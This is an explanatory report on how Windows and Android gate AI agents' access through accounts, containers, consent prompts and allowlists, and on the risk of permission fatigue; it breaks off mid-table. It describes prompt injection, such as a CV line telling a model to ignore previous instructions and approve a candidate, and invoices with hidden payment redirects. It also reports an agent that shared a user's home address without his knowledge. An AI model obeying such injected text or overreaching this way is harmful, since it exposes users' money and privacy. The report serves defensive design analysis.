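# Operating system permissions for AI agents and the evidence on permission fatigue

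## What changes when an AI agent asks for permission

Operating system permissions are the rules that systems such as Windows, Android and macOS use to control what a program may access, such as a folder of photographs, the microphone or system settings. The system's maker writes some of these rules, and an administrator may add others. The user decides the rest, usually through a permission prompt, which is a message that halts an action or access until a person allows or denies it. Allowing it often creates a grant, which is a permission that stays in force for a stated time, scope or caller.

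AI agents now work under these rules too. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf through software tools. A tool is a named operation with defined inputs, such as sending an email. Agents read files, send messages and spend money, and the companies behind the major operating systems have each had to decide when an agent must stop and ask for permission. They started from permission systems built for people and ordinary apps.

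### Permission before agents

Much of the vocabulary of permissions goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined an access control list as the list of principals (roughly, users) who may access an object, such as a file. The paper defined a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading or writing, and revoking as taking away access that someone already has. It also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. A permission prompt is an example of what the paper called a "prescript", a now rarely used term for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

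Access lists control which people may open a file, but they do much less to control which programs may, because a program normally runs with the access of whoever started it. This was a serious problem on Windows XP, where the setup wizard made every account an administrator by default. Any program such a user launched could write to system files, and Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* gives this as the reason for the administrator prompt that followed.

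According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows gives an administrator who signs in two access tokens, which are records of what the account may do, and runs ordinary programs under the weaker one. When a program needs the stronger one, Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt on a "secure desktop" that only Windows' own processes can reach. An administrator answers yes or no, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials. These measures protect the system but do little for the user's own documents, because a program that never needs administrator rights never triggers the prompt. Microsoft warned early on, in its design guide *User Account Control*, that administrators who cannot predict which tasks need approval are more likely to give it when they should not.

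Phones went further and gave each app its own permissions. Up to version 5.1, Android had people grant all of an app's riskier permissions at once when they installed or updated it, before they had used the features that needed them. Since version 6.0, apps have had to ask while they are running, and Android 10 let people allow access always, allow it only while the app is in use, or deny it. Android still grants low-risk permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, without a prompt. It advises developers to ask as late as possible. For example, an app that sends audio messages should request the microphone only after the user presses the "Send audio message" button.

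That advice shows the advantage of asking at run time. The prompt follows from something the person has just done, so the reason for it is more or less obvious.

### What an agent changes

A person gives an AI agent a goal once. The agent asks for permission later, during steps that the person did not choose and may not be watching.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why the app permission model does not carry over to agents. An Android app generally has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare permissions in advance and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent works out its steps from an instruction in ordinary language, so nobody can determine the least privilege it needs until the user gives that instruction. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to comment on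 a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but have no other access to the account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permission to comment should presumably lapse. But the agent has now read text from the page, so any system that works out the new permissions from the agent's whole context is relying partly on words that a stranger may have written.

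Even a well-specified goal does not determine how an agent will achieve it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from a set of records and can either process them itself or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce a report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission for the first does not imply permission for the second. The user also cannot assume that the agent will repeat a method that was acceptable before, because agents do not behave identically from one run to the next.

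An AI agent mostly uses its user's own authority, through access controls that engineers designed for people and conventional services. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a programmer who connects an agent to a code-hosting account with an older kind of access token that carries the "repo" scope (a scope is the named extent of access that a service grants to a client). The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write to every repository the programmer can reach, even though the programmer may have wanted it to post only one comment. Wide access also adds up across apps. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, and that a reviewer who checks them one at a time will miss the danger.

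The last difference is prompt injection, which has no close counterpart in ordinary apps. It is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. A database engine can keep commands separate from data, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing inherent in the model marks some of that text as commands. David C therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a deputy being a component with privileges that an outsider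 can trick it into using. An outsider who tricks an agent this way can do whatever the agent's tools allow.

### Access and use

When an AI agent acts, permission to reach a resource doesn't settle whether a particular use of it is wanted. This gap existed before agents, but it was narrow when a person pressed the buttons and an app did a few known things. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. A "delete email" permission doesn't include the context that determines whether the deletion is appropriate: what the email contains, whether the user is clearing out junk or erasing something sensitive, and whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer.

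*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes a case from September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing about any of this. An agent has to share an address at some point to arrange a pickup, but Robb had not agreed to share his with this buyer at that hour. Security researchers would call this overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the person gave.

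Access control is still worth having, since an agent that cannot reach a bank account cannot empty it. But *AC4A* (2026), which proposes an access control system for agents, acknowledges that such a system can keep an agent's actions within the permissions the user gave but cannot ensure that the agent takes the correct action.

### Five points at which a framework can intervene

A permission framework can involve users when they enable the agent, connect it to an app or tool, approve an action, review a log of what the agent did, or revoke a permission. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows apps. The preview involved users at all five points, except that they could monitor the agent live instead of reviewing a log.

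**Enabling the agent.** Copilot Actions stayed off until the user switched on a setting. For someone who wants no agent at all, that setting is the only choice that matters. Users make this choice before any task exists, so they can judge only whether they want an agent.

When a person connects an agent to an app or tool, they decide which resources it can reach. In the preview, Copilot Actions started with access to a few standard folders, such as Documents and Desktop, and needed authorisation for files elsewhere. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software, the person also makes a decision at this point. They now know which app is involved but still don't know what the agent will do in it.

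**Approving an action.** Zhou and Zhang distinguish an approval from a grant, defining an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The details of the action are known by then, so the prompt can show the recipient, the file or the sum. Per-action approval prompts the person before everything the agent does, which interrupts them constantly and risks permission fatigue, where people take less care with prompts as prompts accumulate. Asking only about sensitive actions interrupts them less, but then something other than the person has to decide which actions are sensitive. Microsoft wrote that Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive steps, which leaves that decision with the software.

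A log can show overreach that nobody noticed at the time if it records the right events and someone reads it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) doubt that these conditions will often be met. The supervisor may see only the final output and not the earlier tool call that mattered, and another company may hold the record of that call. The agent may also act faster than anyone can review.

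Revoking an agent's permission stops future access but doesn't undo past access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor whom Sataua interviewed, gave the example of an agent with access to a credit card account, which will read the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can then withdraw access, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has read. Zhou and Zhang add that if the agent has handed part of the job to a second agent, the second may carry on after the plan changes. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork in early summer 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way inside the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.

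### An errand: find an invoice, save it and pay it

We can compare the frameworks of Windows, Android, Apple and MCP using one small task. A person tells an agent to find an invoice in their email, save it to a folder and pay it. This one-sentence request takes at least five steps.

| Step | Access or action | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Read access to email, quite possibly all of it | No. The access can end, but the agent has read the messages |
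| Open the message and the invoice | Read access to text that an outsider wrote | No, for the same reason |
| Save the invoice | Write access to a folder | Yes, by deleting the copy, unless it overwrote another file |
| Open the bank or payment app | Access to an account, with its balance and past payments | Only in part. The access can end, but the agent has seen the account |
| Pay | An action that sends money to a payee | Not reliably. Getting the money back depends on the payee or the bank |

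Under least privilege, the agent would have access to one message and one folder, and permission to make one payment of a fixed amount. But nobody knows which message the task requires until the agent has searched for it, so the first grant has to be wider than the task.

The errand can go wrong in several ways without the agent exceeding any permission. The agent may pick last month's invoice and pay it a second time. If the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive, it may try again and pay twice; Zhou and Zhang list this sort of retry among the problems that a check on the first call cannot catch. The invoice may contain hidden text that directs the payment to another account (prompt injection), or it may be a plain forgery of the kind that fools people as well. In each case the agent reads the mailbox, writes to the folder and uses the payment app, as the person allowed. Because the agent can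 both read email and make payments, anyone who knows the email address can also try to get the money.

These payments differ from the one the person wanted in their payee, amount and reason. The framework can't show any of these when the person enables the agent or connects the apps, and by the time the person can review a log or revoke a grant, the money has gone. The person can therefore catch an unwanted payment only at the approval just before it, so a lot depends on one click.

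### When a prompt protects

A permission prompt protects the user only if they read it, understand it and sometimes refuse. The rest of this report applies that test to every framework and study.

A user can press Allow without checking who the agent is about to pay. Even users who check the payee may not know whether Allow covers only this payment or every payment the agent makes from then on. If a user approves every prompt, the prompts delay the agent without changing what it does.

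A person with a reliable agent should approve nearly everything, so the approval rate (the share of all prompts that a person approves, whether the action is safe or not) barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose an agent asks before each of 200 payments and one of them is wrong. A careful person refuses only that one and approves 99.5 per cent of the prompts, while a person who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. The catch rate, the share of dangerous or unrequested actions that a reviewer refuses, is 100 per cent for the first person and zero for the second.

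## Windows: separate agent accounts, a contained workspace and consent for connectors

Windows gives an AI agent its own account and desktop, much as it would another person using the same PC, and the agent needs permission to open most of the owner's files. Microsoft announced this design in October 2025 for Copilot Actions and tested it with Windows Insiders, volunteers who run unfinished versions of Windows. This preview leaves most decisions to the user. In October 2026 Microsoft released a second system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which leaves most decisions to developers and administrators, who write an agent's limits in advance.

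### The setting, the account and the workspace

The preview depends on one switch in the Settings app, "Experimental agentic features". According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (last updated 5 December 2025), the switch lets Windows create agent accounts and workspaces but adds no AI of its own. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the device.

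Microsoft recommends reading about the risks first. It warns that models may hallucinate and produce unexpected results. It also warns that prompt injection through a document or part of an app's interface, which it calls "cross-prompt injection", could lead an agent to send out private data or install malware.

Once the switch is on, the agent works under a standard account without administrator rights. The owner can share files with that account as they would with a relative or coworker, and the agent then appears in the folder's access control list. Each agent has its own permissions, so access for one doesn't carry over to another. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026), an agent running under the user's account would pass on that user's access to any PowerShell or Python process it launched. With a separate account, the agent's narrower permissions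 apply instead.

The agent workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent works while the user does something else. Microsoft chose a session because it is usually more efficient than a full virtual machine. The agent counts as another user, so in some preview builds, people who tried to shut down their PC during a Copilot Actions conversation could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

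A separate session also helps protect permission prompts. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists fake interface elements and injected input among the attacks that separate sessions mitigate. An agent able to click on the user's own desktop could in principle press Allow on a prompt meant for the user.

By default, an agent in the workspace can still use every app that is available to all users of the PC and open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open, such as the public user profile. Owners can limit app access by installing apps only for particular users or only for their agents.

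### Access to the six personal folders

Many people keep nearly all their personal files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, which Windows calls "known folders". Microsoft changed the rule for these folders within about two months.

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that Copilot Actions would have access to some of the known folders from the start. On 18 November, the news site Windows Latest (2025) reported that turning on the experimental switch gave agents read and write access to the known folders. At that point, users could keep agents out only by turning the switch off, which disabled the whole feature.

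This weakened Microsoft's claim that the workspace contained the agent, since the agent could access the files most people would want to protect. Windows Latest (2025) raised the conflict with Microsoft in December. In response, Microsoft updated its support page and said it was adding a consent step, so that turning on the switch would no longer be enough to let an agent read personal files.

Whether an agent must ask therefore depends on the build. From preview build 26100.7344 onwards, Windows asks the user by default when an agent requests files in the six folders. Each agent also has a page in Settings where the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Each choice is a standing rule, meaning that the user decides in advance for a whole class of actions.

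Each rule covers all six folders together, so a user cannot use it to let an agent into Downloads but not Pictures. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". "Allow always" is hard to reconcile with that, because it opens six folders with no end date. A careful user could choose "Never allow" and share a single folder with the agent's account, which is closer to least privilege but takes more work than clicking Allow.

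### Signing, logs and the number of prompts

Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that it can revoke and block malicious or badly behaved agents. Revocation stops the agent itself, whereas a user who withdraws folder access leaves it free to do other work. Signing does little against prompt injection, because a properly signed agent from an honest company can still follow instructions hidden in a document.

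Windows activity logs have to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an "Agent ID", an identifier separate from the user's that would make every action the agent takes auditable (Microsoft, 2025). The support page also says that Windows "should" be able to verify an agent's activities with a log that reveals tampering. This is a statement of principle and doesn't establish that the preview already kept such a log.

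Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about how often an agent must ask for approval. One goal on the support page is that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. Further down, the page says users review and approve a multi-step plan, and the agent asks for further decisions "where necessary". Microsoft also says Copilot Actions "may request" approval, which is a weaker commitment than either. For a ten-step task, these standards could mean ten prompts, one prompt or none.

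### Connectors and the on-device registry

If an app offers a connector, an agent can use that instead of clicking through the app. An agent connector is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Developers list their connectors in the Windows on-device registry, where agents can find them. Microsoft supplied the first two. One lets agents find and organise files through File Explorer, and the other lets them change system settings such as dark mode.

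When Microsoft announced MCP support in May 2025, its security executive David Weston said that agents' access to MCP servers would be off by default (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By November, Microsoft had put a proxy between agents and connectors to handle consent, auditing and containment (Microsoft, 2025).

TechSpective (2025) reported in November that when an agent tries to use a connector, Windows shows a prompt that explains the request and offers three choices: allow once, always allow or never allow. Users who choose "allow once" will have to decide again later, while the other two choices last until the user changes them. TechSpective also warned that people might come to ignore these prompts, as they ignore cookie banners and User Account Control.

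Microsoft says users and administrators can log and audit the interactions between agents and connectors, and can manage connectors with a command-line tool called odr.exe. Researchers at Origin reverse-engineered the tool because Microsoft had documented little about how the registry validates clients, manages consent and enforces access. They found a database of users' consent decisions, along with event records of every interaction.

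Because of one rule that Microsoft did document, a user may read the file prompt carefully and still not know what they have granted. In the preview, permission to read the user's files belongs to the host app, which is the app that runs the agent. Microsoft states that if the user grants one connector file access, any other connector in the same session can read the files too. For example, suppose a chat app uses one connector for accounting and another for weather forecasts. If the user lets the accounting connector read an invoice, the weather connector gains access to the same files.

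In the preview, Windows always runs packaged apps with a verified identity in a contained session, but it can't do this for unpackaged apps, including connectors distributed as MCP bundles. Microsoft offers a setting that lets unpackaged apps run with reduced protections for testing, and warns that it may expose the device to additional threats.

### What had left preview by October 2026

The newest part of the system reached general release first. The table gives the latest status Microsoft or the press reported for each feature.

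| Feature | Status | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental switch, agent accounts and workspace | Preview for Windows Insiders | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| Copilot Actions on local files | Preview for Windows Insiders | Microsoft, December 2025 |
| Agent connectors and their registry | Preview | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| MXC process, session and Linux containers | General release | Clubic, October 2026 |
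| MXC micro virtual machines | Experimental | Clubic, October 2026 |
| Management of MXC through Intune, Entra and Agent 365 | Announced for later | Clubic, October 2026 |

Agents on the taskbar, including those from other companies, reached the Release Preview channel as an optional feature on 17 April 2026, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026). In October, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* still described acting on the user's behalf as a future capability of Copilot, which "will be able to" do so with the user's permission.

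MXC, which became generally available on 7 October 2026, is based on the idea that an agent shouldn't set its own limits. A developer lists the files and network destinations the agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code but only read the live server's settings. The container is designed to stop it from changing those settings, even if it decides that doing so would be the quickest way to finish.

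*Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes the containment options available to developers. A process container is the lightest and suits code that a model has just written. A session container gives the agent a separate account and desktop, much as the agent workspace does. Developers can also run Linux tools in their own container, or use a small virtual machine for riskier work.

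MXC also has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks forbidden operations, and learning mode blocks them and records each attempt. Permissive mode records them but allows them unless another Windows protection stops them. This helps developers find out what an agent needs before they tighten the rules. An app's support for MXC therefore doesn't show how tightly the app restricts its agent.

MXC also doesn't cover every agent on a Windows 11 PC, because an app's developer has to adopt it and decide which parts of the agent to contain. According to Clubic, products including GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw already support it, and others, including Anthropic's Claude Code, are due to follow.

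The user has a smaller role in this design than in the 2025 preview. Microsoft's developer guide *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions", which makes the prompt optional. A container in enforcement mode can block a forbidden action without asking anyone. This spares the user a decision but also leaves them no say in where the limits are.

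### What administrators decide

On a work computer, the employer may decide before the employee sees any prompt. Administrators can manage Windows through Group Policy, which controls settings across an organisation's computers, or through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. Microsoft lists a policy for agent connectors that leaves the user in control by default but can also force connectors on or off. A related policy covers agent workspaces.

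Both policies apply to a whole device and cannot be set per user. Microsoft lists the connector policy for Insider builds of the Enterprise and Education editions but not for Windows Pro, so a small business running Pro would have to rely on the choices of each PC's users.

If an administrator forces connectors off, the employee has nothing to approve. If the administrator forces them on, the employee can no longer reject the whole feature but can presumably still refuse a particular connector when the consent prompt appears.

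Clubic reports that Microsoft plans to let administrators use Intune to impose their own restrictions on MXC process containers, whatever the developer has allowed. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, will distinguish the agent's activity from the employee's, and Agent 365 will let security staff monitor agents and intervene, so they could cut off a compromised agent while the employee kept working. In June 2026 Microsoft wrote that teams "can use" Intune to require MXC isolation, but in October Clubic still described Intune control as planned.

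Rules of this kind reduce the number of prompts and so the risk of permission fatigue. They are also set by someone who doesn't know the task. An administrator can sensibly keep every agent out of the payroll folder, but can't know in advance which invoice an employee will want to pay. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) makes the related point that Windows enforces the rule, but the company still has to decide which folders an agent may open and who answers for its mistakes.

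Under Microsoft's 2025 principles, administrators should have no special access to an agent that acts for someone else. Presumably, an employer may restrict an employee's agent but should not be able to take it over.

### Whether to run agents at all

Some critics rejected the whole project. In *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS*, Maruccia argued that agents had so far greatly increased security risks and that no cautious user or reputable enterprise had a reason to use the feature, "perhaps not ever". He was writing about the early preview, and Microsoft had already warned about prompt injection on its support page.

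Microsoft has replied, in part, that the experimental switch is off by default and the taskbar agents are optional. In its October 2026 announcement of MXC, the company went further and argued that customers should not have to choose between giving agents unrestricted access and blocking them altogether.

That reply addresses access fairly well, but prompt injection less well. The consent step fixed the most obvious fault in the first preview, and MXC can confine an agent more tightly than a switch for six folders. But while a container limits what a deceived agent can do, it doesn't prevent the deception, and the agent can still misuse anything its task requires.

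### The invoice errand on Windows

Suppose a person asks Copilot Actions, on a recent preview build, to find an invoice in their email, save it and pay it. The agent starts in its workspace, where it can open a browser or mail program available to all users. Windows generally keeps saved sign-ins separate for each account, so the person would probably have to sign the agent in to the mailbox. Once signed in, the agent can search all the messages, and the folder settings don't protect them because they are on a mail server.

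When the agent tries to save the invoice in Documents, Windows shows a consent prompt. The task requires writing one file to one folder, but the permission covers reading and writing in all six folders. The agent could also use the File Explorer connector, which has its own prompt. Businesses already use that connector for similar work. VentureBeat reports Microsoft's claim that the connector helped Dynamics 365, the company's business software, reduce a 30-minute expense report to "one sentence with high accuracy".

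Payment takes place on the bank's website, so the agent needs no new folder or connector, and neither prompt has to appear. The person will see a request for approval only if Copilot Actions treats the payment as sensitive.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them. If it tries to install software that needs administrator rights, its standard account should block the installation. If it tries to open a private folder outside the six, the access control list should deny access. An agent in an MXC container that can reach only the mail server and the bank could not upload the person's documents to a criminal's website.

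None of these limits would stop the agent from paying a criminal's account, because it would use the same bank website to pay the real supplier. The agent could also email the person's documents to the criminal through the mail server that the container allows. The remaining safeguard is the approval prompt before the payment, but if Copilot's model decides whether to show that prompt, it will already have read the hidden text.

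## Android: which agents may call an app's functions, and what the user controls

On Android, an AI agent can call functions in other apps only if it is on a list of approved agents. Ordinary users cannot add agents to this list, and their control consists mostly of restricting agents already on it.

Google gives agents two ways to use an app. An agent can call a function that the app's developer has declared for agents. If there is no such function, the agent can operate the app's screens, tapping and typing as a person would. Google announced both methods in February 2026 in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) and described them as early beta features.

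### How an agent runs an AppFunction

An AppFunction is a function that an Android app declares so that authorised agents can find and run it. *Overview of AppFunctions*, in Google's Android developer documentation, describes it as the mobile equivalent of an MCP tool. AppFunctions need Android 16 or later and run on the phone itself.

For example, the developer of a to-do app might write a function that creates a task from a title, a due date and a location, and add a description in ordinary language. Google's software library turns this into a file listing the app's functions, and Android indexes the file. When the user says "Remind me to pick up my package at work today at 5 PM", the agent searches the index, reads the descriptions and picks this function. It then sends Android a request with the function's name and the three values. Android wakes the app if necessary, the app creates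 the task, and the agent receives the result.

An agent can also combine functions from several apps. In another of Google's examples, the user asks the agent to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, extracts the ingredients from the result and passes them to the shopping list app, without the user opening either app. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, Gemini (Google's assistant) can fetch cat pictures from Samsung Gallery in this way and show them in its own window.

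Since Android 17, Android no longer identifies the calling agent to the app that runs the function. According to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, it used to pass on the caller's name and signing details, but now leaves the name blank and marks the signature as unknown. Google had already urged developers to treat all callers alike. A bank can still switch off its payment function for every agent, but it can't use these details to refuse only the agents it distrusts. Android and, to a lesser extent, the user now decide which agents may call the function.

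### Who may call a function

The EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission governs these calls, and Google has loosened it twice. Android Authority reported that at first only a system app with the assistant role could hold it, which in practice meant the Google app. Source code on the servers of e Foundation, which makes a version of Android, shows that Google then opened it to privileged system apps in general. MingWei's change, *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, later lowered its protection level to "normal".

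MingWei's change to "normal", the level for low-risk permissions that Android grants without a prompt, came with two conditions: the agent must be on an allowlist on the device, and the user can approve or disapprove its calls. The change would be alarming without these conditions. Android Developers also gives the level as normal in its current list of permissions, and adds that Android enforces the allowlist at runtime. Some entries on the allowlist may carry further requirements.

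Google's documentation is inconsistent. The *Overview of AppFunctions* calls EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS a "privileged" permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. The list of permissions and the source code agree and describe the mechanism in more detail, so they are probably the better guide. The overview may preserve older wording, or it may describe the agents currently on the allowlist. Under either description, a new agent can call functions in its own app but needs authorisation to call functions in other developers' apps.

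Access therefore depends mainly on the allowlist, which Google's engineers describe in the notes attached to their code changes. Liao (2025), in *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags*, describes a configuration setting that determines which agents are valid callers. Android saves a copy of the list so that it can return to the last valid version if a new one is unreadable (vaibsinghal, *Persist AppFunctions agent allowlist to disk*). If the updatable list is missing, Android uses a fixed list that came with the phone.

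A developer can turn the check off to test an agent on their own device. Mak's *Add a new setting key APP_FUNCTION_AGENT_ALLOWLIST_ENABLED* calls such an agent "not-yet-certified", which suggests that agents have to pass some assessment. Mak doesn't explain who carries it out or what it tests.

Google also controls which apps work with Gemini. Developers who want Gemini to use their app's functions have to apply to a preview programme and submit the app. Until Google's platform publishes the connected app, only testers on the developer's list can use it, and only with the version the developer submitted.

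### What the user sees

Most of these checks happen without the user noticing.

| Check | Who decides | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission | Android, when the user installs the agent | No prompt |
| Agent allowlist | Whoever maintains the list, presumably Google on most phones | No prompt |
| Whether a function is switched on | The developer of the app that offers it | No prompt |
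| One agent's access to one app | The user, though the default may be "always allow" | A consent screen in some cases, and a page in Settings |

The user's control over access is the newest of the four, and whether Android asks the user before giving an agent access depends on the app. Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface added a property that developers can set to show that their app supports user control. According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, setting it to true stops Android from automatically giving agents "always allow" access at installation. If the developer sets it to false or leaves it unset, Android grants "always allow" by default, and the user has to find the setting to restrict or block the agent.

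If someone has two banking apps that offer functions to agents, and only one of the banks has adopted the property, an approved agent may have to ask permission before using that bank's app but can use the other straight away. This difference doesn't reflect the apps' risk. Google designed the default for compatibility and says a future Android release will ignore the property. All apps will presumably then come under user control, but Google hasn't given a date.

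Version 37.2 also includes a feature meant to limit repeated prompts. Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession* describes a session that can keep track of the user's consent while an agent works on a task, so the agent doesn't have to ask again if it needs the same app twice in one conversation. The agent can close the session when it has finished. If it doesn't, Android closes the session after a maximum time, which the reference doesn't specify.

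A session begins when the agent gives Android the names of the apps it wants to use. If that requires consent, Android supplies a screen for the agent to open, according to Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager*. Google's sample code specifies an app but no function or values, such as a sum or a recipient, so the consent seems to cover the whole app. A user who lets an agent search their email may also be letting it send messages, if the email app has declared a function for that.

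When Android refuses access, it can report to the agent whether the user refused or the refusal was automatic. Google doesn't define an automatic refusal, though an earlier "never" choice by the user would be an obvious cause.

These additions are part of Android 17 QPR2, the second quarterly update to Android 17. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026) lists the session classes as new in version 37.2, and Centrum.cz's *Android 17 QPR2 přináší vylepšený multitasking, Auracast a nové možnosti nastavení* links that version number to QPR2. The stable update began reaching Pixels on 10 November, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*. It covers the Pixel 6a and most later models up to the Pixel 11 series, as well as the Pixel Tablet, but not the original Pixel 6 or 6 Pro. Other manufacturers' phones usually get such updates later. Even on phones that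 have the classes, a particular agent may not use them yet.

QPR2 adds an "Agents" page to the privacy settings. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found the page in August under Security & privacy, with a description that referred to agents that can "access info or take actions within apps". The page was still empty on the reporter's phone. Google's API provides for screens that list all agents, the apps a given agent can use, and the agents that can use a given app. A user who wants to keep all agents out of a banking app would presumably start from the last screen.

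It is harder to tell how well users can review what an agent has done. Android keeps a history of interactions between apps, and Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract* explains how apps with the right permission can read it, but this doesn't show that the phone's owner can easily read it too. As of August, Google had promised but not released a new privacy dashboard for AI activity and a status indicator called Android Halo, which would show when an agent is working in the background.

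### Operating an app's screens

Many apps haven't declared any functions, so Google is also building a way for agents to operate these apps through their ordinary screens. utzcoz (2026), an engineer who blogs about Android, identifies this system in the source code as ComputerControl. Apps work with it without any effort from their developers, so agents can reach more apps, but developers no longer choose which actions to offer them.

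Google started with a preview in Gemini on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, limited to selected food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the United States and Korea. A user could hold down the power button, ask Gemini to place a complicated pizza order for the family, and do something else while it worked.

Google promises that during such a task users can follow the agent's progress through notifications or a "live view", and can take over manually at any point. These controls are useful to someone who is watching, but a person who has handed over an order so that they can cook or drive may not look at the live view until the order has gone through.

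For that person, the notice before a purchase matters more. McCullough writes that Gemini is "designed to alert users" before it completes sensitive tasks, such as purchases. InfoQ's *Google Unveils AppFunctions to Connect AI Agents and Android Apps* called this "mandatory confirmation", which is a stronger promise because a confirmation stops the purchase until the user agrees, while an alert might only inform them that it is about to happen. Google's sentence also leaves open who decides whether a task is sensitive. InfoQ applied the promise to AppFunctions as well, but McCullough was describing screen automation.

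The source code gives the user one earlier chance to refuse. The version that e Foundation hosts includes one error for when the user doesn't approve a new screen-control session and another for when the phone is locked. The first error shows that Android can require approval, but not that it always does. The second should stop an agent from starting a session on a locked phone that its owner has left unattended.

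Employers have more direct control. In Android 17, agents cannot automate apps inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. Administrators can also switch off AI automation entirely on fully managed phones and in the personal area of company-owned phones, according to Android Developers' *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*.

### What Android can know about an action

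The two routes give Android different information to put in a prompt. Suppose an agent wants to pay a plumber £240. If it calls a payment function, Android receives the names of the app and function, the payee and the amount before the app does anything. Android could show the user the payee and amount and wait for an answer. It could also apply a standing rule, such as always requiring approval for payments above £100. Google's session consent doesn't appear to do either.

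If the agent uses the bank's screens, Android can detect which app is open and where the agent taps, but the tap alone doesn't show whether the button sends the money or goes back a page. Software has to interpret the screen, and in Google's preview Gemini does this while also carrying out the task. Hidden instructions could therefore affect the alert as well as the task, as on Windows.

Screen control does, however, preserve a protection that a function call can lose. Banking apps commonly show a review page before they send money, and many ask for a fingerprint. An agent that operates the screens has to go through that page, where a user watching the live view can read the payee and the amount. The agent may be able to press "Confirm" itself, but it can't provide the owner's fingerprint. A function call can skip the bank's pages, in which case the user gets a final check only if Android,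 the agent or the bank's function provides one.

Structured values also have limits. A developer can give a function a vague name or a misleading description, and a prompt can show the correct payee without revealing that the payee is a fraudster. Even so, function calls are the better basis for payment prompts, because the system can show what the agent has requested without relying on the agent to describe it.

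### The invoice errand on Android

Suppose the person from the earlier example asks an agent on an Android phone with QPR2 to find an invoice in their email, save it and pay it. For the function route, the example assumes that the mail, file and banking apps have all declared suitable functions. For the screen route, it assumes that the agent can use mail and banking apps, which Google's first preview didn't include. The table shows where Google has and hasn't described a prompt.

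| Step | Calling functions | Operating screens |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task | Possibly a consent screen for the apps the agent names | Possibly a request to approve the session |
| Search the mailbox and read the invoice | No prompt by default if the mail app hasn't adopted user control. Otherwise, consent may be necessary | Google doesn't say whether reading email triggers an alert |
| Save the invoice | The same rule, applied to the file app | Google doesn't say whether saving a file triggers an alert |
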